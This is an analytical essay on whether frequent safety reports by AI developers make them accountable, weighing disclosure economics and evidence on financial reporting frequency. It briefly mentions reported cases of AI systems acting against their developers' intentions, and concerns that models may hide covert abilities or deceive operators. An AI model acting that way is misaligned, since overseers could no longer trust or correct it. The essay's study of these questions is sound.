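# Does frequent public progress reporting by AI developers aid accountability?

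## What AI developers publish and what accountability requires

Companies that build advanced AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, regularly publish documents about the safety of their products. They issue some with each new model, some on fixed dates and some after something has gone wrong. The documents cover what the models can do, which dangers the company tested for, what safeguards it uses and how much of its promised safety work it has done. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has required large developers to publish some of this information since January 2026, but much of the rest is voluntary.

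People who follow the industry disagree about whether frequent reporting makes AI companies accountable. Supporters argue that nobody can judge a company they know nothing about, and that a company which must report again in a few months has a reason to behave well in the meantime. Critics respond that a company writing about itself chooses what to mention, and that frequent publication can be mistaken for care. The debate often conflates how often a company reports with what it reports and whether outsiders can check the contents and act on them. A company could report every week and still omit whatever mattered, or report once a year and give inspectors full access to its records.

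### Accountability as a relationship

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountable" often means little more than open or responsible. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but the definition also fits a company, whose forums include regulators, courts, its board, its customers and the press.

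The consequences need not be legal. A minister may have to resign, or an official may have to explain a failure on television. The forum need not impose them itself either, since an ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to apply the pressure. For Bovens, being held to account differs from merely providing information because consequences are possible, even if no one ever imposes them.

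Publishing a report provides only the first part of this chain, and often not all of that part. In Bovens's scheme, the actor must explain itself to a particular forum and cannot freely choose what account to give. Bovens therefore treated transparency as a prerequisite for accountability, not a form of it. A company that posts a safety report on its website has usually addressed nobody in particular, chosen the contents itself and accepted no duty to answer follow-up questions.

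Public reports may do some good even when few people read them. School inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain put their findings on individual schools online, and Bovens noted little evidence that many parents used them to complain or to change schools. Head teachers nonetheless felt a growing obligation to explain themselves in public. The case is encouraging for disclosure, but it differs greatly from reporting by AI developers, who write their own reports, because independent inspectors wrote the reports on schools.

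Forums also need different information. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) points out that investors need to know about a company's financial risks, governments about effects on society, and safety researchers about the systems themselves. A table of benchmark scores may help a researcher or a customer but mean little to a policymaker. So a long report can still contain nothing that a particular forum can use.

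### The documents and what prompts them

Seven kinds of document make up most of the stream.

| Document | Contents | What prompts it |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A model's intended uses, test results and limits | A release |
| System card | A longer account of a model, its safeguards and its safety tests | A release |
| Safety framework | The company's rules for testing its most capable models, and for what it will do if they prove dangerous | The company's decision to adopt or revise it |
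| Risk report | An argument about how large the risks from the company's models are, and why | A date |
| Progress post | The company's account of how far it has got with its own goals | A date, or a finished goal |
| Threat report | Cases in which people misused the company's models | Events, which the company gathers and publishes together |
| Incident disclosure | What went wrong in a particular case, and the response | An event |

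The oldest format is the model card, which Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, traces to a 2019 proposal by Margaret Mitchell and co-authors. They proposed a short standard form in which developers would state who should use a model and for what, and how well it performed across different groups and conditions. In 2022, Meta argued that describing a single model misses most of a product such as Instagram's feed, which combines many models with ranking rules and design choices, and offered a prototype "system card" instead. OpenAI used that name for its GPT-4 safety document, in which it reported that more than fifty experts had taken part in testing and admitted that its examples were selective and many of its evaluations incomplete. Companies still use the labels inconsistently. Samadi observes that Google DeepMind often says "model card" for documents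 that other companies would call system cards.

A safety framework is different because it concerns future conduct. Accountability in Bovens's sense looks backwards, so a framework is less an account than a standard for judging later accounts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, and sets out the protections the company plans at each. The policy is voluntary. Its change log shows nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, so anyone checking a report against the policy has to work out which version applied.

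In the July version, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, separate from the system cards it issues with new models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, presents the company's argument as numbered claims and then lists ways the company could be wrong. For example, its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

Progress posts are shorter. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record a February 2026 goal to build an in-house method that would match the combined efforts of the outsiders the company pays to find ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The company gave itself until January 2027 and said in October that it had met the goal. It has also begun reporting yearly on its progress towards its founding charter.

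Threat reports and incident disclosures describe actual events. Allison-Hope and Wallace describe a threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026, whose cases included a surveillance system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. It was intended for governments, security teams and rival developers who might face the same threats. On incidents, Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, after a series of cases in which AI systems acted against their developers' intentions.

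Developers publish model and system cards alongside releases, so more frequent releases produce more cards. In a single week around the start of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released new models. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, noted that most models come with some mixture of benchmark results, safety evaluations, system cards and technical reports. They also found the evidence hard to compare, since companies often test different things and, even on the same benchmark, may use different versions, tools or settings. A rising count of documents may therefore reflect only more frequent releases, which makes it weak evidence that a company has become more open.

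Reporting at release can also miss models that developers use only internally. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A developer that releases nothing has no occasion to publish a system card, even if its staff are using a more powerful model than the public has seen. Reports on fixed dates can fill that gap if they cover internal models. Under the July framework, Anthropic also undertook to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it had already analysed in public. However, Anthropic makes that determination itself, so it decides when the 30 days begin.

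### What people claim for the reports, and against them

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that sharing detailed risk analyses with the public would improve oversight by society, and that good practices at one company push others to match them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the 2026 version of Anthropic's framework, recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that when colleagues considered changing a safeguard, people often objected that "we'll have to explain why in our next update on that report". This is an employee's testimony about his own employer, but it identifies how reporting can discourage changes to safeguards when another update is due.

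Others want reports on a regular schedule so that they can be compared. Allison-Hope and Wallace prefer formal reports at predictable intervals, with the same categories each time, to an occasional blog post or long essay. One of them works at the non-profit Partnership on AI, and the other has it as a client. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) urged AI developers to adopt recurring reports while the industry was still young. They had earlier scored ten developers on transparency, and the average was 37 out of 100.

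Bommasani and colleagues took seriously the charge that such reports are mainly reputation management. They cited the criticism that social media companies, which had wide discretion over what they measured and how, produced transparency reports that amounted to "ethics-washing", or marketing presented as ethics. They judged such critiques often valid, partly because the companies rarely gave outsiders enough access to confirm the numbers. AI developers' reports can invite the same suspicion. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei wrote that the company owed the public "an honest accounting", then described new protein designs, help with an Ebola outbreak and a worker in Colombia who had found time to cook with their mother.

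Both camps are talking about reputation. Amodei described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the consequence Anthropic named for missing its roadmap goals was that it would "reflect poorly" on the company. The camps disagree about whether a company's reputation depends on what it does or on how it presents itself. If readers cannot tell a careful report from a careless one, the company that writes better gets the better reputation. Karnofsky conceded that nothing in the framework's text forces the reports to be good, and hoped that rivals would feel pressure to match the quality of Anthropic's.

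Some people think progress reports help accountability only if outsiders can check them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Many of the missing details are legitimately secret, so they proposed giving independent auditors deep access to unpublished material and having them report their conclusions publicly. Several of them work at organisations that assess AI companies, which gives them expertise but also a stake in the proposal. They warned that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommended periodic reviews of slow-changing things such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

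Cotra, who works at the evaluation organisation METR, doubts that checking can come first. She thinks the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or refute, and that the more urgent need is for the companies and outside investigators to publish much more evidence. She added that researchers at AI companies already read their rivals' system cards and risk reports to learn how others handle practical problems, but find too little detail in them. If so, competitors are among the more attentive readers of these documents, although they cannot hold a company to account.

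Another objection is to the frequency of reporting. Economists have argued that quarterly financial reports lead managers to favour work that shows results within three months. The equivalent worry about an AI developer is that its staff will pick safety goals they can finish before the next post. This objection has received less attention in AI than the other three views. The closest concern in the AI literature comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who record that critics of social media reporting worry that producing the documents may take effort away from more substantive governance.

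### Three tests

Evidence for or against any of these views has to bear on whether outsiders learn something new from a report, whether they can check it, and whether anyone can act on it.

AI developers do publish new information. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, along with a model card detailing its performance. Until then, online platforms had relied on very few such tools, all of them opaque. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that people in the field had, for the first time, the information they needed to use such a system as effectively as possible. OpenAI published that card because of a product release, not a reporting schedule. A schedule probably did matter in the case Constantin (2026) drew from Anthropic's August risk report in *Anthropic ran 133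 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in that report and downgraded its own verdict from February. A company that has to return to the same subject every few months will find it harder to leave an outdated verdict uncorrected.

Outsiders can check only some of what developers publish. A platform that adopts OpenAI's classifier can compare the published figures with its own experience. Nobody outside Anthropic can count the 133 million exchanges, and readers believe the number largely because it embarrasses the company that supplied it. They don't have that reason to believe good news. For the red-teaming goal, Anthropic chose the target, ran the comparison and announced the result.

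Customers can leave a developer and journalists can embarrass it, but a regulator can penalise it only if a law creates a duty. Under Anthropic's July framework, the chief executive and another senior officer made the final decision on whether a risk assessment was adequate and then informed the board, so only the company's own leadership was certain to judge the assessment.

Stronger consequences do not automatically help, either. Under Anthropic's earlier framework, the company would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed certain danger thresholds. Karnofsky wrote of enormous pressure to conclude that the models had not crossed them, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. A company that stands to lose more from its own findings has more reason to slant them, so it becomes more important that outsiders can check them.

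## What economic theory predicts about frequent disclosure

Since the early 1980s, economists have built mathematical models of what people reveal when they know more than their audience and want to impress it. Most of these models describe a salesman facing a buyer or a manager facing shareholders, but an AI developer reporting on its own safety work is in a similar position. The earliest results suggest that a company cannot hide bad news by keeping quiet, which is encouraging for anyone who favours voluntary reporting. Economists later found common situations in which it can, and others in which reporting more often leads it to do less valuable work.

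### Why silence can count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie, and buyers can count the apples after the sale.

A seller with a full box of 100 apples will say so and collect the full price. Buyers then know that any seller who keeps quiet has 99 at most, so a seller with 99 does better by speaking too. The same reasoning applies to a seller with 98, and so on down, until only a seller with an empty box gains nothing by speaking. Buyers therefore infer that a silent seller has no apples, and that a seller who claims "at least six" has exactly six. Economists call this unravelling.

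Grossman found that buyers' readiness to assume the worst about undisclosed information pushes a seller to disclose it, even if the seller has no competitors and the buyers have never dealt with him before. In this setting, the law needs only to ban lying, not to compel disclosure. If the same held for AI safety, readers could assume the worst about any test missing from a system card, and companies would publish their results to avoid that assumption.

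In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion for a salesman who knows many separate facts about a product and can withhold any of them but cannot misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Milgrom acknowledged that this requires a lot of the buyer, who must be able to check even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

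He also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, up to that number. The buyer assumes that every other fact is no better than the weakest one presented, so she is not deceived, but she learns nothing more exact about the rest. If an AI developer has run 200 tests and most readers will remember only ten, a longer system card does not help those readers, and neither does a second one a month later. Requiring every company to put the same ten results first would help them more, because the company would no longer choose which ten they saw.

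### When readers do not know what the company knows

Buyers hold the apple seller's silence against him only because they know he has counted his apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts whose release would not affect their firms' earnings, such as their own forecasts for the year. One possible reason is that they have no forecast. When managers say nothing, investors cannot tell whether they have no information or bad news, as Jung and Kwon explained in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). According to Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025), silent managers therefore get the benefit of the doubt, and some managers who have bad news take advantage of this.

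A company can hide a bad test result more easily when readers think it may not have run the test. Suppose that a safety test gives a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and that readers know half of all companies never ran it, but not which ones. Readers judge a silent company by the average score they would expect across all the silent ones. A company that ran the test will then publish its score only if it is above about 41. If nine in ten companies have run the test, the cut-off falls to about 24. If all of them have, it falls to zero, and readers assume that a silent company got the lowest score. A rule requiring companies to state which tests they had run would therefore lead them to publish some bad results, even if they could still withhold scores.

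This supports Allison-Hope and Wallace's preference for reports that use the same categories each time, since readers can then notice when a category is missing. A regular schedule alone helps less, because a company that reports every quarter on topics it chooses leaves readers as unsure as before about what it has measured.

Publishing can also have downsides. In a 1983 model by Verrecchia, cited by Duke University, managers release news only if it is good enough to outweigh the cost of releasing it, so silence may mean only that the news was mediocre. Publishing does have downsides for AI developers, since a detailed account of how a model could help someone build a weapon might itself help that person. But a good reason to keep some results secret also gives a company an excuse to withhold embarrassing ones.

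### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman and Milgrom both assumed that sellers do not lie. Grossman had in mind claims that buyers can easily check, such as the weight of a diamond, as opposed to a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to test. Outsiders can rerun a benchmark on a public AI model, but much of what matters in an AI safety report is closer to the doctor's claim. For example, outsiders have no comparable way to test a company's judgement that its model is unlikely to deceive its operators.

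Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed messages from a sender who knows more than the receiver and may distort the truth. Economists call such messages cheap talk when they are free to send and impossible to verify. Sobel and Crawford found that the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that the message conveys more when the two sides want similar things. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that the sender can reveal everything if their interests coincide, but that the receiver learns nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed.

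To see why only ranges are credible, suppose another safety score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the company always wants readers to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. Readers would distrust any exact number because they know the company would inflate it. The company can credibly tell them only whether the score is above or below 30. Readers who hear "below" expect 15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "above" expect 65. A company with a true score of 30 would like readers to believe 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Companies on either side of 30 do best by telling the truth. If companies wanted readers to overestimate the score by 25 points or more, no message would be credible.

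In this example the reassuring message covers 70 points and the worrying one only 30, so readers learn more from the worrying one. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* puts checkable disclosure and cheap talk at opposite ends of a continuum, and a typical system card contains claims from both ends. A developer can move a claim towards the checkable end by giving an outside reviewer access to the evidence, but not by repeating the claim every quarter.

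Grossman suggested warranties as one way round the problem. A buyer who cannot judge how well a car is built can still see whether it breaks down, so the seller can promise to pay if it does. If a seller refuses to give a full warranty, buyers have reason to doubt the car. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for defined incidents. That would work best for harms that are easy to recognise and small enough for the company to pay for, which excludes the worst disasters discussed in risk reports.

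### How frequent reports can shorten a company's horizon

Even honest, checkable reports can do harm if people judge a company on them too early. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed how this can happen even when nobody is fooled. In his model, a manager can raise this year's earnings by skipping investments that would pay more later, such as spending on client care. Investors cannot see what the manager has cut, and they treat higher earnings now as a sign of higher earnings later. They also know the manager is tempted to do this, so they assume the earnings are somewhat inflated and discount them.

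If the manager keeps up the investment and reports lower earnings, investors still apply that discount, as though he had inflated them. Stein compared this to the prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would be better off if the manager invested properly and investors took his figures at face value, but once investors did so, he would gain by inflating the figures again. Suppose a manager discounts the future at 10% a year and expects to sell a tenth of his shares, and investors raise their forecast of annual earnings by 20 cents for each extra dollar earned today. Under Stein's formula, he will pass up hidden investments returning as much as 47%, although any return above 10% would be worthwhile.

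*How Frequent Financial Reporting Causes Managerial Short-Termism* (Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues, 2012) examines how often firms report, which Stein did not. In its model, a manager can invest in a long-term project, a quicker one or neither. The long-term project is worth more in both good and bad conditions, but the quicker one brings in more cash at first. Investors can see that the firm has invested, but not which project it chose or what the manager knows about its prospects. Some owners will sell their shares after the first period and the rest after the second. The manager acts only in the current owners' interests.

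In Gigler and colleagues' model, the manager never picks the quicker project if investors know everything he knows, however impatient the owners are, because the share price already reflects the cash that will come later. If the firm never reports, it never invests, because investors cannot tell good investments from bad ones and price each as an average one, which loses money. A single report after the second period solves much of this problem, and the manager still prefers the long-term project. Adding a report after the first period makes him switch to the quicker project if owners are impatient enough, because the long-term project's weak early cash would lower the share price just as the owners are selling. Gigler and colleagues compared this to the mistake of judging research by its first visible results.

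In the same model, frequent reporting also has a benefit. Managers sometimes invest in projects that they privately expect to lose money, because investors will at first mistake these projects for better ones. An extra report makes it more likely that investors will find out early, so managers start fewer such projects. The firm gets this benefit without any shift to quicker projects if its owners are patient, but if they are impatient, a regulator would have to weigh the reduction in bad projects against the loss of the best ones.

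Gigler and colleagues deliberately left out other possible benefits, such as helping new investors decide what to do next. In their model, frequent reporting helps only by changing what managers do when they know a report is coming. Karnofsky recalled a reluctance at Anthropic to change safeguards, which is an effect of this kind.

Companies might promise to report less often to relieve short-term pressure, but theorists do not find such promises credible, as Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017) noted in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*. A manager with good news would want to publish it, and investors would then grow suspicious of managers who stayed quiet. Kraft and colleagues also gave reasons to expect frequent reporting to encourage long-term investment, since it could make finance easier to obtain and help owners push reluctant managers into long projects. In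 their data on American firms, however, investment fell after firms began to report more often.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are hypothetical. An AI developer can fund one of two safety projects for a year. A visible project, such as a public benchmark, yields 5 units of benefit. A slow one, such as research into how a model forms its plans, yields 8 but produces no results until month 12. Each time the company publishes a report with no results from the slow project, there is a 20% chance that management cancels the project, which then yields nothing.

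With annual reports, the slow project is finished before the first report appears, so it is worth the full 8. With half-yearly reports, it has to survive one empty report, so its expected value is 8 × 0.8, or 6.4. With quarterly reports, it has to survive three, so its expected value falls to 8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 4.1. That is less than the visible project's 5, so a manager who understands the odds will choose it even though the slow one would do more good.

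| Reports | Empty reports in the year | Slow project, 20% chance of cancellation | Slow project, 10% chance | Visible project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5 |
| Half-yearly | 1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 5 |
| Quarterly | 3 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Monthly | 11 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 5 |

If the chance of cancellation is only 10%, the slow project is worth about 5.8 under quarterly reporting, and the company still chooses it. Above about 14.5%, it does not. A company can therefore report every quarter without giving up slow projects if it can convince people that a quarter without results does not mean failure. It could say at the outset when it expects results, then describe what the team has tried so far.

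Such explanations help only if people have reason to believe them, since a team that was making no progress would also ask for more time. An outside reviewer who had seen the unpublished work could give them that reason. Monthly reporting would be much harder to sustain, because the chance of cancellation would have to stay below about 4%. The example leaves out slow projects that deserve to be cancelled, and frequent reports might save money by leading to earlier cancellation of those projects.

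### Reporting work and reporting results

The effect of a report also depends on whether it describes what people did or how things turned out. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, found that an employer benefits from seeing the results of an expert's decisions, but that seeing the decisions themselves can lead the expert to make worse ones. Experts who want to look capable do what people expect of a capable expert, even when their own information supports a different choice.

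In Prat's example, an adviser must say which of two equally likely situations, A or B, has occurred. Half of all advisers are able, but none knows whether he is. An able adviser always recognises A but can only guess when the situation is B, while a poor one always guesses. Saying "A" therefore makes an adviser look able. If the employer sees the advice, every adviser has reason to give the same answer whatever he believes, and he is right half the time. If the employer sees only whether the advice proved right, advisers say what they believe and are right five times in eight. The employer also learns something about who is able, which he can't do when everyone gives the same answer.

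Prat's argument implies that figures on results, such as how often safeguards failed, are more useful than lists of actions, such as tests run, staff hired and policies adopted. If readers treat a familiar test as the mark of a careful company, companies have a reason to run it even when their staff think another test would reveal more.

Fox and Van Weelden showed in *Costly transparency* that revealing results can also make decisions worse when one kind of mistake does more harm than another. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If she calls it safe, she will probably be proved right, which protects her reputation, even if the possible damage is great enough to justify a warning. AI safety involves many decisions of this kind.

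*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* points out that Prat's model also leaves out effort. In earlier models, people work harder the more their employer can see. A company that would otherwise neglect safety testing may do better work when observed, even if it mostly copies its rivals' tests.

Observation also affects how people divide their effort. *Interaction between Information Acquisition, Operating Activities, and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) summarises Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 argument that managers put too many resources into the tasks that most affect observable measures of performance. Aghion and Stein (2008) applied the idea to firms that must divide limited managerial time between increasing sales and raising profit margins, while the stock market shifts its attention between the two. Safety teams also have limited time, so if outsiders compare developers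 by the number of evaluations they publish, staff will run more evaluations and do less of the work that is hard to count. Publishing the same counts more often would probably make this worse.

### Where AI developers differ from listed firms

Most of these models assume that readers correctly work out a company's motives and act on their conclusions. Investors have money at stake, and a share price combines the judgements of many of them. A company's safety has no equivalent price. A customer choosing a chatbot rarely loses anything by failing to notice that a system card omits a test, so the company may face no penalty even if a careful reader would find the omission suspicious. Unravelling is therefore likely to be weaker for safety reports than for financial ones.

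In Gigler and colleagues' model, patient or fully informed investors are enough to prevent short-termism. Investors in an AI developer could be both and still prefer profit to safety, because much of the harm from an unsafe AI system would fall on people who own no part of the company.

AI developers may face more or less short-term pressure than an ordinary listed firm. Stein argued that managers feel more of this pressure when they need to raise new capital, and less when current earnings reveal little about the future, as at a start-up whose main product does not exist yet. Both conditions may apply to AI developers. By the same logic, if readers put little weight on any one safety update, the company has little reason to make it look better than it is.

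Financial reports in these models consist of cash figures, because Gigler and colleagues assumed that a manager's more detailed knowledge was too sensitive or too hard to verify. AI developers write at length and can explain why a project is slow. They also choose many of their own measures and goals, so they can appear to make steady progress however often they report.

In Gigler and colleagues' model, everyone eventually learns what a project earned. Work to prevent a rare disaster may never produce such a clear result, since a careful company and a lucky one can have the same record for years. AI also changes so quickly that a new danger may appear well before an annual report is due. Even three months may be too long to wait for news of a dangerous capability, though it may be too soon to judge a research project. A company could instead disclose incidents and new dangers within days,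 and let people judge its slower research on the date it said results would be ready.

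## Evidence from companies made to report more often

Economists have been able to test the theory of short-termism on listed companies, because American and European authorities have several times changed how often these companies must report their finances. In the United States, firms invested less after they began to publish accounts more often. Researchers found no such effect among British firms that had to start publishing short written updates. AI developers' safety reports are more like the British updates, so it matters why the results differed.

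### American accounts, 1950 to 1970

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, began requiring annual accounts in 1934, half-yearly accounts in 1955 and quarterly accounts in 1970. Some stock exchanges pressed companies to report more often before the SEC required it. By the mid-1950s about 90% of the American companies on the New York Stock Exchange already reported quarterly, but the American Stock Exchange did not press its companies to do so until 1962. Each change therefore made some firms report more often while others kept their existing schedules.

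Kraft and colleagues identified 545 cases in which the SEC or an exchange had pushed a firm to report more often. They paired each firm with one that already reported quarterly and was of similar size and in the same broad industry, and followed both for up to five years before and after the change. A recession or a boom should affect both firms in a pair, so if the first firm's investment fell relative to the other's just after the change, the more frequent reporting was probably the cause.

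The firms that had to report more often cut their yearly investment in fixed assets, such as factories and machinery, by 1.5% to 1.9% of their total assets relative to the firms they were paired with, depending on the measure. The average firm in the wider sample spent 8.6% of its assets a year on capital projects, so the higher figure is more than a fifth of that spending. The cut lasted for at least five years. Beforehand, these firms had invested more than their pairs, by about 1.4% of assets, and afterwards there was no detectable difference.

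Kraft and colleagues found that return on assets barely changed for two years and then fell by 1.4 percentage points over the next three, while sales growth fell by roughly five to six points. This is the opposite of what we would expect if investment had fallen merely because managers stopped funding poor projects, since firms should then have produced as much as before with fewer assets.

The kind of investment that fell also suggests short-termism. Investment dropped by about 3% of assets in industries where capital projects were slow to raise profits, but it did not drop significantly in industries with quicker returns, and firms did not cut short-term assets such as cash and inventories.

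These firms might also have slowed down anyway, since they had been growing faster than the firms they were paired with. But investment in the two groups had moved in parallel for the two years before the change, and adjusting for each firm's age and accumulated profits made little difference to the estimates. Kraft and colleagues concluded that short-termism explained at least part of the fall in investment. They could not test the effect on research spending, which is closer to AI safety work than spending on factories is, because more than 80% of the records lacked it.

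### European written updates

The European Union chose a lighter requirement, partly because officials feared that full quarterly accounts would encourage short-termism. From 2007, listed companies had to publish a statement between their annual and half-yearly reports, explaining important events and describing their financial position in general terms, but they did not have to include accounts. Britain applied the rule from 2007 and dropped it in 2014, so researchers could study what happened after each change.

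*Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2019) compared British firms that had to start reporting quarterly with firms that already did so by choice. Investment fell in both groups as the financial crisis took hold, with no significant difference between them. The result was the same for capital spending, research and intangible assets, and when the researchers replaced the crisis years with 2011 to 2013.

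The statements often left out basic financial figures, which probably explains much of the contrast with the United States. In 2008, 94% of the firms new to quarterly reporting omitted sales, earnings or both. Nallareddy and colleagues also read the 2010 statements of 100 randomly chosen firms. Only 14 included a balance sheet, an income statement, or figures for both sales and earnings. Another 47 gave other numbers, such as industry measures, and 36 gave only a description. The statements ranged from one page to 40.

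A manager who can simply write that business is going as expected has little reason to sacrifice a long-term project for this quarter's profit. Nallareddy and colleagues looked separately at firms that published both sales and earnings, and still found no fall in investment. But such firms made up only 4% of those new to quarterly reporting. Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal, in *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies*, counted 515 newly reporting firms in 2008, so this test covered only about 20.

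Firms that had already been reporting quarterly by choice began to publish less. In 2005, 52% of them gave both sales and earnings, but by 2010 only 19% did. The decline started before the rule took effect, so the rule cannot explain all of it. Nallareddy and colleagues still thought it likely that many firms took the regulator's acceptance of written statements as a signal that they could publish fewer figures. But the share of firms that forecast their sales or earnings for the year rose from 28% to 50%.

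Other researchers found that the European rule did harm. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Ernstberger, Link and colleagues, 2017) reported that firms new to quarterly statements did more to flatter their short-term results by changing how they ran the business, for example by cutting spending they could postpone. Their performance improved briefly and then declined. The effect was stronger where investors put more pressure on firms and where the statements were less informative.

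Nallareddy and colleagues disputed this. They pointed out that the database behind the finding filled gaps with estimates, so a half-year profit of £10 million became £5 million in each quarter, whatever the firm had actually earned. They also objected that the comparison firms came from different countries. They repeated the analysis for Britain with hand-collected data on reporting frequency and found no increase in manipulation. Their result does not show what happened in the rest of the European Union, but the evidence of harm from the written updates is weaker than the evidence from American accounts.

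The conference paper *The Effect of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting on Corporate Social Performance* is closer to the subject of safety. It found that corporate social performance, which covers matters such as how a firm treats its workers and the environment, fell by 10.6% after seven European countries introduced the quarterly rule. The fall was mainly at firms under more pressure from investors or more likely to manipulate their earnings. The new reports were about finances, so the finding suggests that frequent reporting on one subject can draw effort away from another. This is a single study of a period that included the financial crisis, and it needs confirmation.

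### Why most British firms kept reporting

Britain dropped the requirement in November 2014, but Pozen and colleagues found that only 45 of 471 firms had stopped reporting quarterly by the end of 2015. The power grid operator National Grid announced in January 2015 that it would stop, and was the largest firm to have done so by then, according to IR Magazine's *National Grid drops quarterly reporting to stress long term* (2015). Most of the others were small firms that had not been publishing forecasts, and energy companies formed the biggest group.

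Pozen and colleagues suggested several reasons why firms kept issuing the statements. The firms had already set up the process and could write the statements largely as they liked. Some may also have worried that investors would see stopping as bad news, which fits the theorists' view that companies cannot credibly promise to report less.

The firms that stopped reporting quarterly lost more coverage from financial analysts than those that continued, but they did not invest significantly more. With only 45 firms and about a year of data, the study could easily have missed a gradual change. Pozen and colleagues also doubted that half-yearly reporting would free managers to think years ahead, since managers might focus on the next six months instead of the next three. The researchers thought tying executives' pay to longer periods was more promising.

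### What investors gain

More frequent accounts also have benefits, according to evidence from the same period of American history. Fu, Kraft and Zhang (2012), in *Financial reporting frequency, information asymmetry, and the cost of equity*, studied firms between 1951 and 1973 and found that more frequent reporting reduced the cost of equity, which is the return that investors demand for holding a company's shares. The results were similar for firms that were required to report more often. Nallareddy and colleagues put the reduction at more than 0.6 percentage points, so investors who had wanted 10% a year might accept 9.4%.

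Firms invested less, even though cheaper finance should make more projects worthwhile. Kraft and colleagues explained that short-term pressure can outweigh the lower cost of finance, so managers may avoid projects that are slow to pay off.

The effect on how quickly share prices reflect a company's earnings is less clear. Butler, Kraft and Weiss, in *The effect of reporting frequency on the timeliness of earnings*, found little difference between quarterly and half-yearly reporters in the 1950s and 1960s. According to Nallareddy and colleagues' summary of the results, prices reflected earnings sooner at firms that chose to report more often, but not at firms that were required to. Companies that volunteer may have more to tell investors, so their experience is a poor guide to the effect of a legal requirement. Arthur Kraft co-wrote all three of these American studies, and they use overlapping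 data from the same period, so they support one another less than independent studies would.

Formal reports also often arrive after investors have heard the main news. Li and Ramesh (2009) examined more than 240,000 periodic filings that American companies made between 1996 and 2006. About 80% of the quarterly filings followed an earnings announcement, and share prices barely reacted to them. The filings may still be useful to investors as a standard record they can search, compare with other companies' filings and rely on in court.

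Prompt reports of particular events seem to do more to make prices informative. Researchers who studied a later SEC rule found that prices reflected new information better after companies had to disclose important events more often. The improvement was greatest at companies whose disclosures increased most.

### The dispute over half-yearly reports

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting American companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones, alongside the annual report. A company would opt in by ticking a box on its annual report, and would otherwise continue to report quarterly (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*). The half-yearly report would contain the same kinds of information as a quarterly one, and an auditor would still review it. The SEC's chairman said the change would encourage companies to go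 public and stay public.

A group of accounting researchers wrote to the SEC in support, arguing that no single frequency suits every company and that many investors already get the main results from earnings announcements. They acknowledged that companies choose what to include in those announcements, and that managers who intervene more in earnings reporting tend to give fewer details. They also acknowledged that a company deciding how often to report may ignore the value of its reports to people who follow its competitors.

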